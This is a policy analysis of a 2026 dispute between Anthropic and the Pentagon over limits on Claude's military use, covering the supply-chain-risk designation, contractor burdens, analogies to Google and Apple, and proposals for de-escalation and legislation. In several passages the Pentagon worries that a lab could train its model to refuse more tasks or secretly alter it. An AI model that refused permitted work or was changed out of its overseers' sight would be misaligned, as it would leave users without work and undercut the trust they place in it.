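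Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the loss were $2 billion, the contract would be worth signing only if the chance of a break with the government were below about 9 per cent. This calculation uses revenue rather than profit and ignores later contracts, so it doesn't estimate how labs decide. But it shows how even a small risk of a dispute can be reason enough not to sign when the penalty is ten times the size of the contract.

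A lab can also reduce that risk by accepting whatever terms the government proposes, so the same calculation might lead it to obey rather than withdraw. Buyers usually protect themselves against hold-up by finding a second supplier. When IBM chose Intel's processors for its personal computers, it insisted that another company be able to make them, so AMD began producing Intel's designs. The Pentagon did much the same after February.

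### The military's seven months without a clean break

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's products, although it had called the matter urgent. President Trump gave it six months from 27 February to phase out Claude, and the department's own order allowed 180 days from early March. Both periods had ended by early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department still expected to need until the end of the month. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

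The delay had practical consequences in the Iran war, where the US military reportedly kept using Claude after the talks collapsed. Some of that use probably ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing battlefield data and finding targets. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a News International article relaying Reuters, reports that Claude was part of Maven, the military's main AI system, and that the military had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg, committed the military to Maven while it still contained the excluded model. On 9 March, six days after Hegseth signed the designation, Feinberg wrote to commanders that Maven would become a programme of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

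In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the cost of the change or a comparison of the replacements' performance. The length of the transition is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, but weak evidence that losing Claude harmed any operation.

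The Pentagon may also not have stopped using Anthropic's models completely. Freedom Bunker quotes Emil Michael as telling CNBC in November that it was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities, or "for those things that they refuse to do". His claim is narrower than the spokesperson's and probably more accurate, since the National Security Agency, which had been using Anthropic's Mythos, is part of the Pentagon.

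In the same interview Michael complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. By February the company had given up most of its restrictions and was defending only two. He may have been describing an older policy, or the two sides may still disagree about what the last draft allowed. Neither has to reconcile its account of the policy with the other's while they are not negotiating.

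### Contractors caught between two other parties

Defence contractors had invested their own money in a relationship they did not control. A company that had built a product on Claude had no part in the talks and could lose work whichever side was right.

Four technology trade associations described the effects to the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer had told contracting officers to notify contractors of the ban within 30 days, and contractors had to certify in writing within 180 days that they complied. She allowed no waivers except temporary exemptions that she alone could grant in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The associations said contracting officers were in practice demanding compliance within days or weeks.

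Certifying this is hard because programmers use Claude to write code throughout a product, and the company often cannot tell afterwards which lines came from the model. Other contractors use Claude to test their software's security. Some members of the associations expected to need at least six months to rebuild products to the same level of security, and many had found no substitute for Claude in some of their work.

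The associations warned that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. But they were supporting Anthropic in court, and they named no company that had turned down a contract. Their account of the compliance work is more convincing because most of it follows directly from the Pentagon's own instructions, although they gave no total cost.

Judge Lin's court heard that one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. In March Anthropic assured customers that the formal order was narrow, but Hegseth's post gave them reason to doubt that.

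The ban also affected agencies that were not involved in the dispute. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The two had been working together since 2024 to prevent Claude from helping people build nuclear weapons, and in 2025 they announced a filter for detecting dangerous requests. It is unclear whether the orders covered that project. If they did, a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons interrupted the kind of joint safety work that deep collaboration should include.

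### Staff and the public

Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February that supported Anthropic's refusal and opposed the designation (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the extra language in its contract "window dressing". In March, 38 people who work in AI told Judge Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage open professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

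OpenAI also lost its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski. TechRadar's *‘These actions are unprecedented and unlawful’* quotes her as writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to how OpenAI had reached its agreement. Staff who do not fear the government can therefore still make cooperation harder, by leaving a lab that cooperates on terms they dislike. However, one resignation and 38 signatures are few for an industry that employs many thousands of people, and OpenAI kept its contract.

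The public reacted faster. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on 28 February from the day before, after OpenAI announced its deal. That estimate covers one day for a product with hundreds of millions of weekly users, and people who delete the app can keep their accounts and use the website. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, but that ranking reflects new downloads, so it does not show how many people switched for good.

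The backlash probably affected OpenAI's contract more than its business. Within three days the company announced stronger wording on surveillance. Other labs could draw a different lesson from this than from Anthropic's punishment, since refusing the Pentagon had won Anthropic customers and accepting had embarrassed OpenAI.

### Other labs and investors kept coming

The evidence against the fourth step is considerable. Eight companies signed agreements for classified work on 1 May, two months after the government shut Anthropic out. Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon was beginning to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Someone had invested in adapting those models to one customer, which fear of hold-up should discourage.

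Investors also remained willing to back Anthropic. Some had raised concerns with the company in March, but in November it sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which had signed with the Pentagon in May, accounted for $21 billion of that. Although part of this met an earlier commitment by Google, three military suppliers were doing the sort of business with Anthropic that Hegseth's post had forbidden.

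Anthropic's revenue also grew quickly, reaching $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47 per cent more than in the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By 31 October it was taking in money at a rate of $81 billion a year. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September.

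The dispute could have cost Anthropic money even though it grew this much. Adevărul reports that the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. A loss of $3 billion would be less than 4 per cent of its annual revenue rate in October, so demand for its coding tools could easily have hidden it.

Judge Lin's injunction also limited the damage. She suspended the President's ban and Hegseth's post after less than four weeks, so Anthropic's accounts don't show how customers and investors would have behaved if both had stayed in force. Anthropic also has a large commercial business, whereas a start-up that earned most of its money from defence work might not have survived long enough to win in court.

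Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of the dispute's effect. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed at about $97, and were near $88 before trading began the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. Most of the fall came before he spoke, and the wider market was falling too. He had made the same point in September, a day after the Commerce Secretary spoke about the company, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Each repetition reminds investors and contractors that the dispute is unresolved.

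### Whether firmness secured the supply

The Pentagon can argue that it benefited from refusing to give way. A buyer that accepts a supplier's conditions because it depends on the product encourages other suppliers to set conditions too. In January the Pentagon depended on one frontier lab for most of its classified AI work. By May it had eight suppliers that had accepted lawful operational use, and no other lab appears to have publicly refused its terms since.

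The Pentagon is right that it ended up less dependent, but it is less clear that the designation helped. OpenAI signed before Hegseth had signed the formal orders, xAI had already accepted "all lawful use", and Hegseth had said that no other vendor raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, the designation only added a warning to companies that might refuse in future, and any refusals it prevented can't be counted.

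Altman said that enforcing the designation would be "very bad for our industry and our country", although OpenAI had just taken over some of Anthropic's work. Anthropic called the designation a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling creates uncertainty for commercial technology firms that want to work on national security. CCIA was one of the four associations that had supported Anthropic in court.

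The more likely harm is that companies will keep signing contracts but say less. Lyskawa (2026) reported that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Fewer public quarrels might be good for everyone, but Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that his own product was unreliable, which a military buyer needs to hear. If labs come to think that bad news about a model will look like defiance, they may soften or omit it, and the number of signed contracts would not reveal the change. This loss of information would harm joint testing and threat sharing most.

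### Google after Project Maven

Google was the first well-known company to fall out with its staff, and then with parts of the defence establishment, over military AI. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven label objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

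Some officials were angry, but the Pentagon let Google's Maven contract run out and did not try to stop other companies from dealing with Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract was $1.3 billion. Google kept some defence business. In December 2022 it won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and signed an agreement for classified AI work in 2026.

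Cooperation recovered, but Google took more than four years to win a comparable cloud contract. Much else happened in that time, including the war in Ukraine and a general shift in Silicon Valley towards defence work. The case still suggests that a refusal need not do lasting harm when the government treats it as an ordinary commercial decision. It also suggests that a company may drop its restrictions when it wants the business, which supports the Pentagon's view that officials should not rely on them.

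### Apple after the FBI case

Apple's dispute with the FBI began after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly refused because he thought the software would endanger every iPhone. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of Apple. In a Pew Research Center poll, 51 per cent said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said it should not.

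On 21 March, the day before a hearing, the government asked for a delay because someone else had offered a way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's technical teams had communicated badly, and that an outside vendor had been close to a solution while officials were telling the court they needed Apple's help.

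No court decided whether the government could compel a company to weaken its own product, and Apple and the government had the same dispute again. In 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, publicly criticised Apple for not unlocking two phones belonging to a gunman who had attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI again got into the phones without Apple's help. In 2022 the FBI objected when Apple offered users stronger encryption for their backups. Throughout these years Apple kept handing over data from its own servers in response to ordinary warrants.

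In the Apple case, cooperation continued where settled rules governed it and stayed poor on the one question that nobody had resolved. That pattern fits what happened in 2026 better than a general collapse of trust does. CAISI has continued to test Anthropic's models and the company's civilian sales have continued, but the Pentagon and Anthropic remain as far apart as before on limits to military use.

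Neither older case shows what happens when a punishment reaches a company's other customers. In one, the government lost a supplier, and in the other it dropped its demand, but it did not bar either company from other firms' defence work. Anyone who expects relations to recover as they did with Google is assuming that this difference does not matter.

### Measured, asserted and still invisible

The measured effects are mostly short-lived or small, such as a single day of app deletions and one senior resignation. The largest is the seven months the Pentagon needed to replace Claude, which burdened the side that imposed the designation. No lab is publicly known to have refused to work with the US government because of what happened to Anthropic.

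The larger effects are still claims by interested parties. Anthropic's estimate of billions in losses and the trade associations' prediction that companies will retreat from government work both come from one side of the lawsuit. The Pentagon's claim to have gained reliable suppliers is no better established, because the new arrangements have not yet been through a serious disagreement. Duffy claims that the United States is eroding the trust that sets its companies apart from Chinese ones. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because the Chinese open-weight models she cites were already gaining users before February.

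Some effects would be hard to see even if they were serious. A start-up that decides against building a classified product does not announce it, and an engineer who avoids a lab because of its military work just takes another job. The effects might be easier to see in long projects. A lab that feared a sudden break would be reluctant to train its models at a government site or commit to five years of security work to protect its weights from foreign states. If labs keep accepting short contracts but avoid projects like these, the dispute will have done harm that is not visible in the May agreements.

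The effect on allies will be the hardest to isolate. A foreign ministry that turns away from American models may be reacting to the designation, the June export controls, or both.

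## Ways to de-escalate a dispute

De-escalation lowers the stakes and the threats in a dispute, but may leave the disagreement unresolved. Apple's dispute with the FBI calmed down in 2016 when the FBI unlocked an iPhone without Apple's help, though the legal question stayed open. In a settlement, both sides also accept an answer to the disputed question.

Giving in also lowers tension, but it can set a bad precedent. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause on 27 February, the threats would probably have stopped that afternoon, but other suppliers would have learned that threats work. The Pentagon feared that if it gave way, suppliers would learn that they could win by refusing. A court can only decide whether someone broke the law, and neither of the 2026 rulings ended the dispute.

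### Why two sides can miss a deal they both prefer

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight. War harms both sides, so there should be a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. His reasoning applies to other conflicts that harm both sides, including a break between a buyer and a supplier.

Suppose the possible contract terms range from 0, where Anthropic gets everything it wants, to 1, where the Pentagon does. Suppose also that a break would leave the Pentagon at 0.7, because it could get most of what it wants from another lab, but that the Pentagon would lose 0.1 from disruption and Anthropic would lose 0.2 from lost business. The Pentagon then prefers any deal above 0.6 to a break, and Anthropic prefers any deal below 0.9, so both are better off with any deal between 0.6 and 0.9. In general, if a break leads to *p*,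 and the Pentagon loses *a* and Anthropic loses *b* from the break, both prefer any deal between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Fearon gave three reasons why sensible negotiators might still fail to reach a deal that both prefer to a fight. They may know things about their own strength or resolve that the other side doesn't, and have a reason to exaggerate. They may not trust each other to keep a deal once circumstances change. Or they may treat the issue as indivisible, so that no compromise is on offer.

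### February 2026 as a failed bargain

In February neither side could tell how far the other would go. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, so officials had some reason to think it would give up the last two under enough pressure. Hegseth had threatened two measures that contradicted each other, and only one earlier use of the supply chain laws was publicly known, so Anthropic had some reason to doubt his threats.

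Suppose the Pentagon thought a break would leave it at 0.95, while Anthropic thought it would leave the Pentagon at 0.5. With the same costs as before, the Pentagon would accept nothing below 0.85 and Anthropic nothing above 0.7. Neither side could close that gap by stating its resolve, because a bluffer would say the same thing. Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier were better evidence that he was ready to lose the contract. Officials could still have read them as a bluff, since no other lab was yet ready to replace Claude.

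Mistrust of promises was probably the bigger obstacle. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, recorded hours after Hegseth announced the designation, the interviewer said the Pentagon claimed to have agreed in principle to both restrictions. Anthropic complained that the wording let the department set them aside. If both accounts are right, the two sides had agreed on which uses to restrict but not on whether the agreement would be binding.

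Anthropic's doubts look more reasonable in hindsight. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A February promise based on the directive would have depended on a text the department was about to change. The Pentagon had a similar worry that Anthropic could train the next Claude to refuse more tasks, or ask for more exceptions once more systems depended on Claude.

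Both sides also spoke as if the issue were indivisible. A senior Pentagon official told CNN that the dispute had always been about "one fundamental principle" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*). Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 per cent of the uses the Pentagon wanted, but he would not compromise on the rest. Fearon doubted that many issues are indivisible, because people can usually split the difference or trade something else. This issue could be divided, since OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, with exceptions, and on 4 March Michael was still bargaining with Amodei over a few words.

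By then each side had seen the other carry out its threat, so uncertainty about resolve explains little of the deadlock since. Mistrust explains more, but Fearon's model also assumes that a break hurts both sides. Judge Lin found that Hegseth acted partly from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic (quoted in Freedom Bunker). If the Pentagon gained 0.3 from punishing the company instead of losing 0.1, it would accept nothing below 1, and no deal would suit both sides. In that case, making punishment less attractive should come before better drafting.

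### The attempts at peace in 2026

OpenAI made the first attempt to de-escalate the dispute, with mixed results. Hegseth signed the designation despite OpenAI's appeals, which the company had weakened by agreeing to a contract that made it easier for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic. But by 2 March the Pentagon had accepted wording on purchased data that Anthropic's negotiators could have used.

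Investors and trade bodies had less influence over the Pentagon. Some investors raised their concerns with Anthropic, which had already offered to leave quietly, and trade associations supported the company in court. Gold reported that lawyers for Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, studied the designation and concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon and could work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Their interpretation limited the damage without requiring a concession from anyone.

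On 5 March Amodei apologised for his leaked memo. He said Anthropic had had productive conversations with the Pentagon about serving it within the two exceptions, or about a smooth transition if that proved impossible. He also said in the statement that the company would sue. Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation, one day after emailing Amodei that they were very close. The reason for the change is unclear, but Amodei may have made a denial more likely by describing private talks in public, since officials who had just declared a company a threat would look weak if they admitted they were still bargaining with it.

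Michael then widened the dispute from two sentences in a contract to how Anthropic trains Claude, which is much harder to negotiate over. Days after Anthropic sued, he told CNBC that a company with different policy preferences "baked into the model" would pollute the supply chain, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt's Decision to Label Anthropic as 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026). However, he denied that the government was urging private companies to avoid Anthropic. He also said the designation was "not meant to be punitive", as The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reported.

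Relations with the rest of the government improved after Anthropic changed who spoke for it. Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Calls Anthropic A 'Supply Chain Risk'* reports that Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, held several conversations with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick's department had imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models and then lifted them. On 2 September he said, "We trust Anthropic," and, when asked about Amodei, "They've done what we asked." His answer suggests that compliance mattered at least as much as Brown's diplomacy.

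Michael responded to Lutnick's comments the next day, saying that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, concluded that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. But the two officials were addressing separate legal matters, since Lutnick controls export rules and only the Pentagon could withdraw its own designation.

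The government's mixed message may still hurt Anthropic. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, said in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* that companies might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target. Civilian agencies seemed less worried. The Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July.

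Michael's television interview on 20 November set back de-escalation again. Asked whether Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, he said that a company was a risk by definition if weapons developers could not use its software. Freedom Bunker also quotes Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complaining that the administration should have coordinated its message while Anthropic's shares were falling. Michael was answering a question, so the interview may not have been a planned attack. But it shows that any official can undo months of quiet work in a few minutes unless someone senior decides who speaks for the government.

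### Small steps in return for small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for hostile powers that don't trust each other enough to negotiate. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he advised one side to announce a series of small concessions and carry them out on schedule. That side should invite but not demand similar concessions, and keep enough strength in reserve to answer an attack. Each concession has to be easy to check and too small to be dangerous. If the other side responds, the next concession can be larger.

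In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Within days the American and Soviet governments agreed on an emergency hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. The case is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the announcement helped, because the two powers had nearly gone to war over Cuba the previous autumn and both wanted to reduce the danger.

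Anthropic could begin by publishing its current terms for government customers. It would lose little by doing so, and publication would show whether Michael was right that the terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The Pentagon could then confirm in writing that defence contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the military. Next, it could let a few contractors use Claude to test the security of their software, under temporary exemptions like those it provided for in March.

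Osgood's method depends on each side seeing the other's concessions and believing that more will follow. The Pentagon's one known concession on bulk data, dropping the word "unlawful", reached Amodei privately on the day he received the designation letter. Someone who receives a concession and a punishment together will probably pay more attention to the punishment. The method would also need one official who could promise a schedule on the government's behalf, and Lutnick could not do that for the Pentagon.

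### Leaving without a penalty

When the two sides can't agree, the least damaging remedy is to let them part like any buyer and seller, as the Pentagon and Google did over Project Maven. A contract could commit the Pentagon to ending the agreement in the usual way if the lab refuses a use, and to designating the lab a supply-chain risk only if there is evidence of sabotage or hidden changes. In return, the lab would promise to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's promise may be hard to enforce, because courts do not readily read a contract as giving up a power that Congress granted. Congress could make the promise easier to enforce by writing it into law.

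The contract should also set the length of the exit period. The Pentagon gave itself six months to drop Claude and took about seven, so nine months would be a realistic minimum. During that time, the lab would keep the existing model running and make no unapproved changes, and the old restrictions would stay in force. The President's June memorandum already stops vendors from disabling a model that troops rely on, but the government has not promised in return to take no action against a lab that leaves.

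When the government has several interchangeable suppliers, a break with one does less harm, so officials are less tempted to make threats. Hegseth might not have raised the Defense Production Act in February if another lab's model had been running on the same classified systems. But the second model has to work in practice, and in January Claude had no substitute that did.

More suppliers also make a settlement less urgent. On Fearon's scale, if the Pentagon would now lose only 0.02 from a break and Anthropic 0.05, the range of deals both prefer to a break shrinks from between 0.6 and 0.9 to between 0.68 and 0.75. That is roughly the situation in December 2026. The Pentagon has eight other companies on its classified networks, and Anthropic's revenue has grown without the Pentagon's business, so neither side loses much by leaving the dispute unresolved.

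### Testing a disputed use together

Anthropic and the government could jointly test the reliability of autonomous weapons, which Anthropic doubts. They would have to agree on the pass mark before the test, and Anthropic would have to promise to drop its restriction on any use that passed.

One possible standard is in Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, which would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the system makes no more errors than trained human operators, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). If human operators misidentify one target in every 100, a model with the same error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Testers would need about 300 faultless trials to be 95 per cent confident that the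 model was better than the humans.

The trials also have to resemble war. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, which tests in clear weather alone would probably have missed. Someone independent should run the tests. The Pentagon's operational testing office is the obvious candidate, but Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

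A test might settle the dispute over missile defence, where both sides say they want a capable system, but it would not help settle the one over surveillance.

### Contract appeals and mediation

American law already has a procedure for disputes between agencies and their suppliers. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a company takes its claim to the official who manages the contract. If the official rejects the claim, the company can appeal to a board such as the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Standard contracts usually require the supplier to keep working during the dispute, so the military does not have to wait for a judgment. The board's judges also act as mediators when both sides ask.

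This would help if the two sides disagreed about whether a particular search breaks an existing clause. It would not have helped in February, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about what the next contract should contain. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was also an "other transaction", a flexible type of contract that generally falls outside the act, so labs that sign such agreements have to write their own dispute procedure.

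One option is a panel of three people with security clearances, one chosen by each side and the third chosen by the first two. In an emergency, the military would act first and the panel would review its use of the AI afterwards, so officers would not have to ask the company for permission. The Pentagon might still dislike outsiders judging its operations, but it would have less to fear if the panel could decide only whether the contract had been broken and could not give orders to commanders.

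Mediation needs a private channel and a mediator both sides trust. OpenAI could not fill that role because it was Anthropic's rival and gained from the break. The D.C. Circuit's mediation programme could bring the two sides together while the rehearing request is pending. The White House might have more influence, because it has authority over both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. It has reportedly worked around the dispute once already, when its chief of staff approved the National Security Agency's continued use of Anthropic's models.

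### Putting the limits into law

If Congress forbids a use, "any lawful use" no longer includes it, and a lab doesn't have to ask for an exception. The advocacy group ARI argued for a statute in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It objected, among other things, that Directive 3000.09 leaves "levels of human judgment" undefined.

The main legislation is the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets Pentagon policy. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described both chambers' versions for fiscal 2027 as efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power. The table shows where this bill and the main separate proposals stood in early December 2026.

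| Bill | Main effect on military AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation, Senate version (S. 4784) | Bans some uses; requires human responsibility for force | Approved in committee; no vote by the full Senate |
| Defence authorisation, House version (H.R. 8800) | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy; requires incident reporting | Passed 216–212 on 22 July |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Bans some uses; adds oversight | Sent to committee in June |
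| AI Guardrails Act | Bans three uses, with a waiver for autonomous weapons | Introduced; the Senate version has similar bans |
| HALO Act | Gives a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons | Introduced |
| S. 5601 | Requires security reports from large AI suppliers | Sent to committee in September |

The Senate version is based largely on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would ban using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or to carry out some kinds of domestic surveillance, and it would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Unlike Slotkin's bill, it has no waiver, according to Just Security. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and the Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses.

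These rules would settle only part of the dispute. They don't require a person to approve each strike, so Anthropic's restriction would still be stricter, and Liang reads the text as largely endorsing autonomous weapons. The text is less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, although surveillance seems to have been the harder issue by the end of the talks. Senators have therefore written firmer rules for autonomous weapons, where the two sides were closer.

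The House version leaves more to the Pentagon but covers more of the planning. It would extend the update of Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. That would include a model that produces a list of targets for an officer to sign, though neither version specifies how much time or evidence the officer needs. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon would need some kind of governance for the systems it used to plan strikes in Iran.

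Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct domestic surveillance of Americans or deploy most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. This bill comes closest to writing Anthropic's two red lines into law. Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would add protections for whistleblowers. On classified networks, these protections could matter as much as the bans, because few people besides insiders would know about a violation.

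S. 5601, by Gillibrand and the Republican Jim Banks, would require some AI companies to report how they prevent theft of and tampering with their models, and to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). It would apply to companies seeking Pentagon AI contracts totaling at least $100 million, if they or the makers of the models they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. The bill does not limit any use of AI. Regular reports on tampering could ease the fear that a lab might secretly alter its model, which was a major reason for the designation. They could also give a hostile official more material to justify another designation.

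None of these bills would remove Anthropic's designation. The proposal that would most directly affect future disputes, mentioned in a July report from Judge Lin's courtroom, would stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. A lab could then refuse terms without risking its other defence customers, and the Pentagon could still buy elsewhere.

### Congress changes hands

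Every bill still pending when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire. In July, a Senate vote to begin debate on its defence bill fell short, 50 to 46, and the Senate has not taken up the bill since. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise that both chambers could pass in December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that, at the start of December, lawmakers were also trying to add restrictions on chip exports to China.

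Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Reed, who helped write the Senate's AI rules, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and would control the next draft. Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House committee, plans to examine contracts with private companies. He could ask for the terms of the May agreements, which are not public.

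Democrats may prefer to wait for a stronger bill, and Republicans may prefer to pass a weaker one now. Waiting is risky for supporters of firm limits, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate and overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both chambers. The House approach looks like the easier compromise in December because it leaves the details to the Pentagon.

The change of control could also make the dispute harder to resolve. Most of the bills that restrict AI use come from Democrats, and hearings about Anthropic could turn its red lines into a partisan issue. Republican support for the Senate text and a new AI caucus led by members of both parties reduce that risk. Any new statute will take months to affect contracts, so the two sides will have to manage the dispute themselves until then.

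### Settling the bulk-data clause step by step

The clause on bulk data, which concerns profiling Americans with purchased records, is the best candidate for a settlement because the two sides nearly agreed on it in March. The plan below starts with the steps that are easiest to take and to reverse.

1. Both sides stop commenting on each other in public for 60 days, and each names one negotiator. The Pentagon may object that silence makes it look unsure of a designation that a court has upheld. Anthropic may object that, as a listed company, it has to keep investors informed. Exempting court filings and legally required disclosures would meet both objections.

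2. Lawyers with clearances sort 30 invented searches into permitted, forbidden and disputed. Tracing whom one suspected foreign officer met would be permitted. Finding where a crowd of protesters sleeps would be forbidden, which should be easy to accept now that the Pentagon has agreed with OpenAI not to track Americans deliberately. The Pentagon may worry that the examples will become binding precedents, and Anthropic that they will miss future uses. The examples should therefore guide how people read a rule, without replacing it.

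3. The negotiators write the rule about the search, whatever dataset it uses. An analyst could search bulk data about a person or device if the unit had recorded a foreign intelligence reason, but could not ask Claude to build profiles of anyone else. The Pentagon will object that spy hunters often start without a name, for instance by looking for a phone that has appeared near three bases. Anthropic will object that anyone can type in a reason. As a compromise, such a search could first return only the number of matching phones, and a Pentagon lawyer would have to approve it before Claude identified them.

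4. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews a random sample of searches every three months and reports to the armed services committees. Anthropic learns only whether the reviewers found a breach. The Pentagon may not want its secret logs to leave the department, so the committees' cleared staff could read them there. Anthropic may doubt the inspector general's independence, because Trump dismissed the previous one in January 2025. Giving both parties' committee leaders the full report would help.

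5. If the reviewers find a breach, or the two sides can't agree on a disputed search, either side can start a nine-month exit on frozen terms, with no designation for using that right. The Pentagon will object that it might lose a supplier in the middle of a war, and could ask for one extension of six months. Anthropic will object that a later defence secretary could ignore the promise, and will want Congress to put it into law.

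6. On the same day, Hegseth suspends the FASCSA order for work under the new contract and Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to put its rehearing request on hold. The Pentagon will not want to give up a court victory, and Anthropic will not want to lose its place in court while the order exists. Either side could therefore end the pause after 90 days.

The fifth step is the most likely to fail, because it depends on a promise that the government may not be able to make binding without Congress. The Pentagon also has less reason than the lab to start, because it now has other suppliers. But both sides could lose if the rehearing request goes forward, since the full court could adopt Judge Henderson's narrower reading or leave the panel's ruling in place.

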